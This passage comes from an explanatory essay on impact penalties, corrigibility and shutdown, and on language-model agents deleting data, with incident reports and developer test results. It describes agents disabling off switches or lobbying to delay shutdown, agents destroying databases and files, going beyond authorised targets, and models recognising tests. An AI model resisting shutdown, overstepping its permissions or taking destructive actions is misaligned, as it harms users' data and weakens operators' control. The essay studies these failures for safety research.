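With λ = 0.67, the detour earned 0.79 and the short route through the vase earned 0.62. If the robot has tried both equally often, the average is 0.705, so the algorithm makes the detour more likely and the short route less likely, each with a strength of 0.085. Without the penalty, the rewards would have been 0.8 and 1, and the algorithm would have favoured the short route.

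The penalty has changed the robot's behaviour without requiring the network to represent impact. The network may have learned to protect other people's options in general, to steer around vases, or just to turn aside at that corner. All three would earn the same reward in this room, but only the first would protect a laptop on the floor of another room. A penalty in the training signal therefore need not become an aim of the trained agent, and a proof about agents that maximise the penalised reward doesn't automatically apply to it. This also weakens Armstrong's attack, since a network that has only learned to turn aside has no reason to build a subagent, but it gives no assurance about what a more capable network would pursue instead.

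Turner drew a similar conclusion about the power-seeking theorems. He wrote that he had been wrong to defend reasoning about optimal policies, and that the theorems are more informative about goals that a system represents internally and uses for planning.

Critics replied that Turner had overcorrected. Some systems choose actions by searching for those with the highest reward. AlphaZero, the chess and Go program, plans ahead in this way, as did most of the AUP agents in the small gridworlds. The penalty is part of what such a system pursues, so there is a direct concern that it will search for loopholes. Other critics noted that some training algorithms provably approach an optimal policy in the long run, though Turner considers that limit a poor guide to the systems people train. His argument also doesn't rule out that a trained network might learn to pursue reward.

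In SafeLife, AUP could still reduce side effects when every episode used a new board, which is some evidence that its agents had learned something more general than how to avoid disturbing particular patterns. But all the boards came from the same generator, so the result doesn't show whether the agents would stay cautious in a different kind of environment or if they became much more capable.

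## How low impact differs from accepting shutdown

Nobody can yet be sure that an impact penalty will work in a new environment or a more capable agent, so operators need a way to stop an agent when its penalty fails. The penalty doesn't guarantee that they can, because an agent can satisfy it fully and still keep its operators away from the off switch. Accepting shutdown doesn't replace the penalty either, because an agent that always stops on command can still do great damage before anyone tells it to stop.

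Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. They list four requirements:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least reports the fault.
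- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a corrigible agent as one that follows an overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, uses the narrower term "shutdownable" for an agent that shuts down when people want it to, whether or not it would also repair a broken shutdown button.

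Low impact limits what an agent does to the world, regardless of who is watching, while corrigibility governs how the agent responds when its operators intervene. The two overlap when the agent could change its operators' control over it, for example when a robot could cut the cable to its own off switch.

### One without the other

Suppose the delivery robot halts as soon as anyone presses its stop button. It needs only one step to get from the corner to the vase, so unless an operator sees where it is heading and presses the button within that step, the robot breaks the vase without disobeying anyone. The button does not change which route earns more reward.

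The opposite case occurred in Correction, the gridworld in which an agent can finish its task only by disabling its off switch. The agent with relative reachability disabled the switch, because avoiding shutdown did not reduce the set of states it could reach. Full AUP did not disable the switch, because its penalty counts gains as well as losses and its rollouts compare staying on with an actual shutdown.

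Two of the AUP variants that failed, one that used the starting state as its baseline and one that had no model, left the switch alone only when Turner and colleagues raised λ above 1. At that setting, an AUP agent gains nothing by reaching its goal.

Even full AUP only penalises avoiding shutdown, so a large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty. In a simplified calculation, suppose the robot's auxiliary Q-values add up to 14 while it is on and 0 once it is off. Disabling the switch has a scaled penalty of 14/14 = 1, which subtracts 0.67 from the robot's reward when λ is 0.67. Reaching the goal ends the episode and subtracts another 0.67. With a task reward of 1, the total is 1 − 1.34 = −0.34, so the robot accepts shutdown. With a task reward of 2 and the same λ, the total is 0.66, so the robot disables the switch.

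AUP also favours shutdown only when the agent would be shut down if it did nothing. Suppose the operators instead ask the robot to drive to its dock and switch itself off. Doing nothing would keep its auxiliary values at 14, while obeying would reduce them to 0, so AUP penalises obeying. AUP would also penalise the robot for repairing a broken off switch that it expects the operators to use, although Soares and colleagues want a corrigible agent to make such repairs. Turner once asked that an impact measure never make an agent less corrigible, but AUP does so in these two cases.

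### Stopping a plan halfway

Turner also wanted impact measures to be "shutdown-safe", meaning they should penalise any plan that would have a high impact if someone disabled the agent partway through. His example was juggling bombs, which is harmless only as long as the juggler keeps going. The cloud repair described earlier is a milder case. If an operator stopped the agent after it had shut down the faulty service but before it had installed a working version, customers would have no service.

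Soares and colleagues describe an agent that receives the shutdown signal while putting up a building. If it lets go of its heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it first takes down everything it has built, parts of the agent must stay active for hours or days. An instruction to dispose of anything dangerous before stopping would let the agent interpret "dangerous" in ways nobody intended.

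Inaction rollouts offer some protection here, because an agent that simulates doing nothing is also simulating what would happen if someone disabled it. A juggling robot would therefore incur a penalty as soon as it threw a bomb into the air. Lindner and colleagues found such rollouts too restrictive for actions like jumping and suggested simulating the agent's current policy instead. That would let the robot jump, but also juggle bombs, because the simulated robot always catches them. A designer who expects to use the off switch therefore has a reason to keep inaction rollouts.

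### Making the agent indifferent to the button

Soares and colleagues rejected the idea of making an agent corrigible by adding more penalties for deceiving its programmers, blocking the shutdown button and so on. A penalty for deception gives the agent a reason to look for ways of influencing its programmers that don't meet the definition of deception. Impact penalties are hard to trust in capable agents for much the same reason. Soares and colleagues compared adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They wanted an agent with no incentive to resist shutdown.

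They therefore looked for a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, that meets five conditions. It should make the agent shut down when someone presses the button. It should give the agent no reason to prevent the press and no reason to cause it. The agent should build other machines only if they also obey the button. In all other respects, the agent should pursue its normal goal.

Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 if it carries on working. If shutdown is worth 4, it gains 6 by keeping people from the button. If shutdown is worth 15, it gains 5 by getting someone to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. At exactly 10 it has no reason to do either, but the right number changes whenever the agent's prospects do. Utility indifference, a technique that Armstrong introduced, keeps the two sides equal by adding a correction to the utility of shutdown:

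U = U_N if nobody presses the button,

U = U_S + f if somebody does,

where U_N is the utility of the normal goal, U_S rewards shutting down properly, and

f = E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press].

An indifferent agent expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the shutdown button, so it won't give up any utility to change the probability of a press. An impact penalty lowers the reward for changing the world. Indifference changes only what the agent receives after a press, so it gives the delivery robot no reason to go around the vase.

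Soares and colleagues found two serious faults in utility indifference. First, the agent won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines it builds obey the shutdown button, because the correction term f compensates it for any resulting loss after a press. Second, the agent acts as if nobody will press the button, which gives it a reason to arrange for a press whenever things go badly. Suppose a coin toss gives it 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so an agent that assumes no press expects 10. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit to doing something destructive after every disappointment, so that people would press it.

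*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) adds that a simpler form of indifference fails if the agent can gain even slightly by avoiding the button, for example by reusing the button's parts.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) developed the idea further with a simulated car factory. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car made before people press a button to end petrol production, and −2 for each one made after. Electric cars always earn 1. People would normally press the button after six steps, but the agent can give up a tenth of its production in any step to lobby for a later press. The agent lobbied if it had any power to do so, and with enough power it postponed the press beyond the factory's 25-step life. Raising the reward for electric cars made after the press to 2 removed the incentive to lobby, while raising it to 2.5 led the agent to lobby for an earlier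 press.

Holtman's safety layer calculates this balance when someone presses the button, so the designer doesn't have to guess it in advance. Holtman proved that the resulting agent meets all five conditions, including the one about machines it builds, in worlds without forces strong enough to break its safety features. A later paper by Holtman described an agent that meets all five conditions but is still less corrigible than people would want, so the conditions may be incomplete.

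Safe interruptibility, which Laurent Orseau and Armstrong proposed in 2016, applies a form of indifference to an agent that is still learning. Suppose an operator often stops the delivery robot in one corridor because children play there. The robot gets less reward there and may learn to avoid the corridor or the operator. A safely interruptible agent learns the same behaviour it would have learned without the interruptions. The method keeps interruptions from distorting the agent's estimates of reward, while an impact penalty adds a term to the reward.

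### Leaving the decision to a person

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models a robot that aims to maximise a person's utility but does not know exactly what that utility is. The robot can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person can allow the action or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 6 or −4 to the person. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always knows which value is correct, waiting is worth 0.5 × 6 = 3, because the person allows the action only when it is worth 6. The robot therefore leaves the switch alone to benefit from the person's knowledge.

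The argument holds only if the robot is uncertain and the person is reasonably reliable. If the robot is sure that the action is worth 6 and expects the person to decide wrongly one time in ten, waiting is worth only 5.4, so it acts without permission. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the balance a designer has to find between a robot that is too certain about an irrational person, and so has less reason to wait, and one that is so uncertain that it waits too often to be of much use.

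Soares and colleagues had already doubted that uncertainty about goals would be enough to make an agent accept being stopped. They gave the example of an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be uncertain whether opiates or stimulants work better, and willing to learn, but it would still resist attempts to stop it drugging people. In the off-switch game, the person can protect a vase only if they know it is on the agent's proposed route. An impact penalty can protect the vase even if nobody knows it is there, provided the measure of impact covers vases.

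### Thornley's theorems

Thornley proved three theorems about agents that can influence their own shutdown button. The First Theorem is that an agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome where the button stays unpressed, and try to cause one if it prefers the outcome where the button is pressed. The Second Theorem suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The Third Theorem is that agents patient enough to be useful will accept a loss now to prevent or cause a press later, and that more patient agents will accept larger losses.

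Each theorem holds only under certain conditions, so a designer who wants an agent to leave the button alone has to make it violate at least one of those conditions. The First Theorem assumes that the agent cares about the outcomes of manipulating the button but not about the manipulation itself. AUP violates this condition because it penalises the act of disabling the switch, but an AUP agent may still disable the switch if the task reward is high enough, as in the example with a reward of 2.

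Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the First Theorem leaves out what happens when someone asks the agent to stop. A dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but may still drop it when its owner tells it to. An agent that hears a shutdown request learns that continuing may be dangerous, so it may come to expect a worse outcome if it stays on. If it also cares about people's wishes, it will not see manipulating the button after a request as neutral. Thorstad accepts that agents won't always do what people want, but says it takes a further argument to show that they would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

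This reply is fair for agents that take warnings seriously, but it is less reassuring for an agent whose objective covers only boxes. If an operator asks the delivery robot to stop because of a vase, the request contains no information that lowers the robot's expected reward.

Thornley and colleagues have tried to violate the theorems' conditions in another way, by training agents to have no preference between longer and shorter lives. Such an agent has preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Thorstad describes a small grid in which an agent has two steps to collect coins but can gain three more by pressing a button that delays shutdown. An ordinary agent presses the button to collect both coins. The trained agent is equally likely to end up with two steps or five, however many coins the extra steps would bring. It therefore has no motive to resist shutdown, but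 it is less useful. The training also gives it no new reason to avoid a vase, since a run can last equally long whichever route the agent takes past it.

### Where the two aims help and hinder each other

Low impact makes corrigibility more useful because it gives operators time to notice and undo what an agent has done. If someone who checks on a robot once an hour finds that it has moved a vase into a cupboard, they can stop the robot and put the vase back. If the robot has broken the vase, stopping it only prevents further damage. Corrigibility can also make up for gaps in a measure of impact. A robot that doesn't know the bathwater in a bucket matters to its owner can still stop when the owner shouts.

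Some remedies for side effects make shutdown harder. Lindner and colleagues warned that rewarding an agent for every step a rescued vase stays off the conveyor belt gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. With a reward of 0.1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, staying on after the rescue is worth up to 0.1/0.01 = 10. A single reward for the rescue would not create this incentive, because the agent would have nothing more to earn afterward.

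### Nayebi's ranked objective

A designer who wants an agent both to have low impact and to accept shutdown has to decide which takes priority. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for utilities in which no amount of one good can make up for a loss of another. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2026) ranks goals in this way, with deference first, low impact second and the task third.

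| Rank | Term | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | Waiting for approval, instead of acting without it or switching itself off |
| 2 | Switch access | Leaving the chance that the off switch works unchanged |
| 3 | Truthfulness | Sending only true messages |
| 4 | Low impact | Changing a set of auxiliary utilities as little as possible |
| 5 | Task | Doing the job well, on a scale from −B to B |

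The low-impact term is a version of AUP for an agent that can't observe the whole state. It compares what the agent believes after its action with what it would have believed after doing nothing for one step. The agent takes a weighted sum of the five terms, with weights far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a loss on any safety term.

For example, suppose B is 1 and the smallest possible impact above zero is 0.1. The weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. The penalty for the smallest impact is then 0.1 × 21 = 2.1, while the most the agent could gain on the task is 2.

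Nayebi's main theorem concerns a single round of an off-switch game in which neither the human nor the AI sees everything. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) had shown that giving either side more information in such a game can make the AI defer less. Under Nayebi's objective, every optimal agent waits for approval whatever it believes, preserves the switch, tells the truth and minimises its impact. It pursues the task only within those limits.

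The theorem does not guarantee that the agent benefits people, because a careless overseer can approve harmful proposals. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are independent. To guarantee a non-negative expected benefit, Nayebi adds two assumptions from Carey and Everitt. Vigilance means that the person always switches the agent off when its action looks worse than shutdown, given the available information. Caution means that immediate shutdown has an expected value of at least zero. Vigilance is demanding because the agent asks before every action and the person must never approve out of habit.

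The low-impact term also depends on which auxiliary utilities the designer chooses. Nayebi's two main examples concern whether someone could still switch the agent off and whether its values remain unchanged, so neither would protect a vase. A designer could add a utility that does, but the ranking puts avoiding any measurable impact ahead of the whole task. If the agent can propose doing nothing, and every useful action slightly changes some auxiliary utility, it will always propose doing nothing. Nayebi suggests ignoring impacts below a threshold, which would permit small impacts, but the designer would again have to choose a number.

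A further theorem allows for errors in learning the objective and in planning. In one round, the probability of a violation is at most

C · (ε_plan + 4ε_model),

where ε_plan is the planning error, ε_model is the largest error in the learned objective in any situation, and C is smaller when the gaps between the weights are wider. With the weights above, C is about 11, so an objective that is wrong by 0.025 in a single situation already pushes the limit above 1, and it guarantees nothing. Larger weights widen the gaps, but they also magnify errors in the terms they multiply.

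Nayebi extends the result to many rounds and to agents that create copies of themselves, provided the copies inherit the same five terms, but the conditions are hard to meet. Each safety margin must exceed 2Wγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and W is the sum of the weights, with the last one multiplied by B. The margin for low impact is smaller than that term's own weight, while W is more than 4.5 times that weight. γ must therefore be below 0.1, so that a reward one step away counts for less than a tenth of a reward now. The AUP gridworlds used 0.996. The upper bound on the probability of a violation also grows quickly with the number of rounds, by a factor of more than a billion over ten rounds when γ is near 0.1. The guarantee therefore gives little assurance about agents that plan ahead, which are the most likely to foresee shutdown and prevent it.

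Even in a single round, the ranking does not specify what the agent should do before it shuts down. In Nayebi's game, obedience comes before low impact, and the agent switches off immediately when the person refuses approval. A robot that has lifted a vase and is waiting for permission to carry it across the room would switch off if the operator said no. The ranking does not settle whether the robot should put the vase down first, which is the question Soares and colleagues raised about the half-finished building.

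## Whether current language-model agents avoid irreversible damage

Nayebi's ranking and the impact penalties it draws on require a designer to write down what an agent should pursue. Developers instead build language-model agents by training a neural network on text, rewarding it for completing tasks and following instructions, and connecting it to tools such as a command line or a company's cloud account. This process does not necessarily penalise the agent for deleting a file. Whether the agent leaves other people's data alone depends on its training, its written instructions and the limits on its tools. Incidents, developers' own tests and a few experiments give some evidence of how well these prevent damage.

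### A database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It deleted the data in nine seconds with one call to the cloud provider, Railway. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* relies on the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane.

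Rental firms lost reservations and new sign-ups, and some could not find records for people arriving to collect their cars. Live Science did not report whether PocketOS recovered the data. If Railway held a copy that the call couldn't reach, the company could have restored the database, but that would not have helped customers who had already left without a car.

An operator would have had nine seconds to press a stop button, and the backups gave no protection because the agent could delete them too. Crane argued that companies are connecting agents to live systems faster than they are building the necessary safeguards. This is a fair criticism, since an approval request might have prevented the deletion. But it doesn't explain why the agent made the call at all, when a careful employee with the same access would have checked first.

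OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, introduced Sol as the company's new flagship model. By 12 July, the OECD's incident monitor had an entry on the model, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), but the entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage and doesn't independently confirm the reports. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes separate complaints from three developers. One of them, Joey Kudish, said the model completed his task correctly and then began a cleanup. Nobody had confirmed that a single flaw caused all three cases, although OpenAI had documented related behaviour in testing before the release.

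These accounts show that agents in ordinary use can destroy valuable data, but they can't show how often it happens because they don't give the total number of sessions. People are also more likely to report a lost database than a session in which nothing went wrong, while some losses may go unnoticed for months. A newly released flagship model attracts more attention than an old one, so a cluster of complaints doesn't prove that the new model is worse. Comparing models requires testing them in the same situations and counting the losses.

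### Rewarding a model for leaving edits alone

Developers can train a model against a kind of damage they have already seen. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes how a request such as "clean the folder" can lead a coding agent like Codex to run a command that permanently deletes files. OpenAI found that its Codex models were more likely to attempt something destructive when they came across changes the user had made during the task.

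During reinforcement learning, OpenAI therefore had a simulated user make edits that conflicted with the model's work, and rewarded the model if it did not revert them. OpenAI also added instructions to Codex's command-line program for the model to raise conflicting edits with the user before continuing, and built a new test of how well the model preserves a user's changes.

Reverting the user's edits is a form of interference, the problem that the sushi test revealed in impact penalties with a starting-state baseline. Suppose the user has changed 20 lines since the agent began. A penalty of one point for each line that differs from the starting state would fall by 20 if the agent discarded the user's work. An inaction baseline would include those 20 changes, because the user would have made them anyway. OpenAI's training doesn't need a baseline to discourage interference, because the simulation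 records which edits came from the user.

The training also covers a gap left by Codex's sandbox, which by default blocks network access and lets the agent edit files only in the current workspace. An agent without network access could not have sent the call that deleted PocketOS's database. But the user's unfinished edits are inside the workspace, so the sandbox does not stop the agent from overwriting them.

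The drawback is that a model could learn to preserve edits that conflict with its task without learning to be careful about deletion in general. The cleanup Kudish described came after the task was finished, and a reward for tolerating conflicting edits during a task gives a model no direct reason to avoid such a cleanup. The delivery robot's training had the same weakness, since the robot could have learned only to turn aside at one corner.

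### What the developers' tests count

Developers publish test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described two new tests of destructive behaviour, which it built because its main new concern about the model was reckless action in pursuit of a user's goal.

One test puts the model in the middle of a task on a simulated production system. The task is hard to finish without side effects, time is short, and no human is available for guidance. Another language model generates the result of each tool call, so there is no real system to damage. The model fails if it takes a destructive action or is "ineffective", for example by giving up at the first difficulty without looking for a safe alternative. Counting both as failures prevents a model from getting a perfect score by doing nothing, which is how an agent with an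 impact penalty would behave if λ were large enough.

The other test uses real coding sessions inside Anthropic in which a model had behaved destructively, for instance by deleting files or stopping jobs without permission. Anthropic cut off the record of each session just before the destructive action, had the model being tested choose the next action, and used a language model to judge that choice. The sessions came from Claude Opus 4.6 and versions of Mythos Preview.

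In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then designed a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol, which it tested without the safeguards used in the released product.

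*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview card, gives the older models' scores on Anthropic's tests.

| Test | What counts as failure | Earlier models | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated production system | A destructive action, or giving up too soon | Opus 4.5: 25.0%; Opus 4.6: 8.2% | Mythos Preview: 0.8% |
| Continuing real coding sessions | A destructive next action | Opus 4.6: 40–48% | Mythos Preview: 18–25% |
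| Staying in scope | Going beyond the authorised target | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Within each row, the newer model does much better, but the rows can't be compared because they count different things. The 0.8 per cent for Mythos Preview consists of 0.3 per cent destructive actions and 0.5 per cent ineffective runs, so the 25.0 and 8.2 per cent for its predecessors probably also include both. OpenAI's test concerns permission, which is separate from reversibility. An agent can read a file outside its authorised target without damaging anything, or permanently delete a file within that target.

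Mythos Preview scores 0.3 per cent on one destructive-action test and around 20 per cent on another, but neither figure is an estimate of how often it destroys something in everyday work. In the coding sessions, every trial starts at a point where some model did damage, so a high rate is unsurprising. Anthropic took the rates below 50 per cent as a sign that such behaviour is unusual, since the models often acted differently when restarted from the same point. The simulated scenarios are also designed to tempt the model into destructive actions.

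Building test cases from past failures can also favour a new model. Suppose two models are equally reckless, one with files and the other with running jobs. If all the test cases come from the first model's mistakes with files, the second will look safer. Anthropic acknowledged this bias and tried to limit it by using records from both of the models it was comparing. Mythos Preview did better on both sets, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the set.

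A score of 0 also doesn't rule out failures. A model that goes out of scope in 3 per cent of cases has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 100 independent trials without a failure. It could also behave differently on tasks unlike those in the test. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI claims more broadly that the model is significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data, in realistic browsing and office settings.

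Anthropic observed more reckless incidents with Mythos Preview than with earlier models, even though its measured rate of reckless tool use was lower. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to wider use and partly to worse behaviour in early versions. If a model is half as likely to do damage in each session but people use it ten times as much, the number of incidents rises fivefold. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* describes a case in which a user asked an early version to stop a particular evaluation and warned it to be careful, but the model stopped all evaluations for all users.

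### Evidence from audits and from inside the models

Anthropic also runs a broad behavioural audit, in which one model invents situations to probe another and a judge model scores the results. The audit scores "reckless tool-use", which Anthropic defines as consequential actions that go beyond what the user asked for and could have hard-to-reverse side effects. Researchers proposed impact penalties to address a similar concern, but the audit relies on a judge model applying a written definition instead of computing a deviation from a baseline.

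Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that reckless and destructive actions were significantly less common than in the two previous Opus models, based on about 2,600 audit sessions per model. Some people who tried the model before release still complained that it deleted files when the need was debatable, and others that it stopped too early or asked unnecessary questions. A model can be too careless in some sessions and too cautious in others, so making it more hesitant overall would not necessarily prevent harmful deletions.

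In a related test, Anthropic gave models computer tasks that it had made impossible, such as tagging a software issue that was not in the list. The model should tell the user that the issue is missing, but an overeager model creates the issue and tags it. Opus 4.8 did this less often than any earlier Claude model, whether its instructions encouraged or discouraged it. Creating a spurious issue is easy to undo, but the same behaviour could do more harm if the missing item were a payment.

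These results call for some caution because models can often tell a test from real use. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.8 to rate how likely each session was to be a test, it easily distinguished fully simulated sessions from real ones. It had more difficulty with sessions that continued real work in a sandbox, which is a reason to use tests of that kind. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Opus 4.8 could distinguish real sessions from synthetic copies of the same tasks with 79 per cent accuracy. Anthropic also suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, and this changed the model's behaviour only modestly. The low rates are therefore probably not just a result of the model recognising tests, though they may be somewhat too favourable.

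Progress has not been steady. In its card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic ranks the model's overall behaviour slightly behind that of the earlier Mythos Preview, and reports that it still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Analyses of the model's internal activity suggest that it represents these actions as transgressive while it carries them out. Telling such a model that deletion is serious might not be enough, because it may already represent deletion that way.

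According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, similar analyses of Mythos Preview found that when Anthropic strengthened internal patterns associated with being peaceful or relaxed, the model deliberated less and acted destructively more often. Strengthening patterns associated with frustration or perfectionism had the opposite effect. These models' caution therefore seems to depend partly on whether they stop to consider the consequences, whereas an impact penalty would apply however long an agent deliberated.

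### Telling a model what its tools do

Small models may fail for a simpler reason, which is that they have not learned what each tool does to the world. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office with a calendar, mailbox, contacts and task list. Each tool has one of four declared effects, and each effect comes with a rule:

- *Pure* tools only calculate, for example turning "next Friday" into a date. The model shouldn't call them for a value it already has.
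- *Read* tools look something up. The model shouldn't repeat a lookup if nothing has changed.
- *Write* tools make changes that someone can correct later, such as moving an event. The model should read the current state first.
- *Destructive* tools delete data, reach other people or move money. The model should propose the action and wait for confirmation.

Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipient may already have read it. Each declaration also records which data a tool reads and writes, and whether calling it twice has the same effect as calling it once. A program can then replay an agent's calls and check whether it deleted something without permission, sent the same message twice or changed an entry it had not read. No person or other language model has to judge the result.

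Kovalenko and Redchych trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, on roughly 21,000 examples of tool use. Before training, the model made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 office tasks. The first trained version made none, and the success rate rose from 53 to 99 per cent.

They then tested whether the agent applied what it had learned in an online shop with 17 tools that were not in the training. The destructive actions there were placing an order, cancelling one and requesting a refund. A task counted as successful only if the agent completed it and followed the safety rules.

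| Version of Qwen3-4B | Successful tasks | Unconfirmed destructive calls in 547 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.4% | 7 |
| Trained on office tasks | 82.6% | 24 |
| The same, with effects in the tool descriptions | 83.9% | 19 |
| Trained to decline when no offered tool fits | 73.9% | 64 |
| Trained further on pairs of good and bad actions | 67.1% | 5 |

Training on office tasks made the model more successful in the shop but also more likely to spend money without asking, which the success rate alone would not show. Kovalenko and Redchych attribute this to the model having learned to ask before using particular office tools rather than before irreversible actions in general. Before training, it had a habit of asking before any purchase, and the training weakened that habit.

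The model in the third row could see each tool's declared effect, and a third of the office examples in its training used different names for the same tools. The share of purchases it made after confirmation rose from 32 to 50 per cent, but the overall reduction in violations per task was not statistically significant. Kovalenko and Redchych suspect that the model needed to see destructive tools under many more names.

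Training on pairs was the method most like training against a list of forbidden acts. Each pair contained a correct next step and a mistake at the same point, such as deleting an event instead of asking. This produced the fewest unconfirmed calls in the shop, but the model's task success rate was 16.6 percentage points lower than that of a model given the same amount of extra training on correct examples alone.

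Three other small models made 1, 2 and 2 unconfirmed calls in the shop before training and 45, 6 and 39 afterwards. Part of this increase may come from the models doing more, because before training they completed far fewer tasks and one rarely called a tool. It is uncertain whether much larger models would lose the habit of asking for confirmation in the same way.

Asking for confirmation doesn't always protect the user. In a harder set of office tasks, two events had the same title and only the date showed which one to delete. The first trained version deleted the wrong one in 12 of 29 cases, even though it almost never broke the rule about asking. The simulated user confirmed what the model proposed, but a real user might notice the wrong date if the confirmation request included it.

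### Adjusting the penalty after each loss

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, adapts AUP's impact penalty to language-model agents with a method called Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO). AUP needs a Q-value for every auxiliary goal, and nobody can calculate those for an agent working on a company's software. CCO instead uses scores from a set of overseers, each of which can be a smaller language model, a simple rule or anything else that gives an action a number.

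At each step, the agent has several possible actions, including a cautious baseline action a₀, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. The penalty for an action a in state s is

Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|,

where qᵢ is the score from overseer i. The agent then picks the action with the highest value of

U(s, a) − λₜ · Δ(s, a),

where U is its own estimate of how useful the action is and λₜ is the penalty weight at step t. The overseers don't have to agree on what the agent should do. An action incurs a large penalty if their scores for it differ greatly from their scores for the baseline.

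After each action, the system observes a loss ℓₜ between 0 for no harm and 1 for the worst harm, and updates the weight:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α).

The designer chooses α, the average loss they are willing to accept, instead of a fixed λ. The constant η sets the size of each adjustment to λ. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01. Nine harmless steps cancel one harmful step, so λ stays steady when one step in ten does harm.

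The guarantee is that the average loss over the steps from 0 to t is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/(t + 1),

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight large enough to make the agent always choose the baseline. If λ₀ is 0, λ̄ is 1 and η is 0.1, the second term is 0.11 after 100 steps and 0.0011 after 10,000. The limit holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent meets. It does require several conditions:

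- The numbers of possible states and actions are finite.
- The baseline action is always available and never causes a loss.
- Every other action has a penalty greater than 0.
- The starting weight is no more than λ̄ + η.
- The system observes the exact loss after every step.

The paper relaxes the last condition to allow for some noise or delay. For some agent tasks, the safe baseline is the hardest condition to meet. In the cloud repair described earlier, doing nothing more after the halfway point would have left customers without a service.

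The guarantee still holds when the overseers are poor, but it is weaker. Suppose a harmful action is worth 5 more to the agent than the baseline. If the overseers' scores produce a penalty of 0.5, a penalty weight λ of 10 is enough to stop the action. If the overseers hardly notice the difference between the action and the baseline, and the penalty is 0.05, λ has to reach 100, and the agent may do a great deal of harm before it does.

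The paper tested CCO on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which players can gain an advantage by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each action was. Five overseers, all running the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each action for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The loss was the number of ethical violations beyond the smallest number possible at that point, so the agent was not penalised for violations it could not avoid. The results for one game are averages over ten runs of 100 steps each.

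| Setting | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| CCO, target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| CCO, target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| CCO, target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The violation rates stayed fairly close to the targets. The agent slightly exceeded the strictest target, which the guarantee allows after only 100 steps. At the loosest target, it committed about 40 per cent fewer violations than without a penalty and earned about the same reward. In a separate test on software repairs, weaker reviewers kept a coding agent's deliberate sabotage close to a chosen rate, but the agent solved fewer problems.

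The game was easier than most real work in that the system knew the safest choice at each step before it acted. A language model identified the violations for every available action, and the baseline was the action with the fewest. A company that could identify the safest action this reliably would already have solved much of the problem. The violations were also mostly ordinary wrongs, such as deception, rather than permanent damage to the game world.

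### Named acts and general measures

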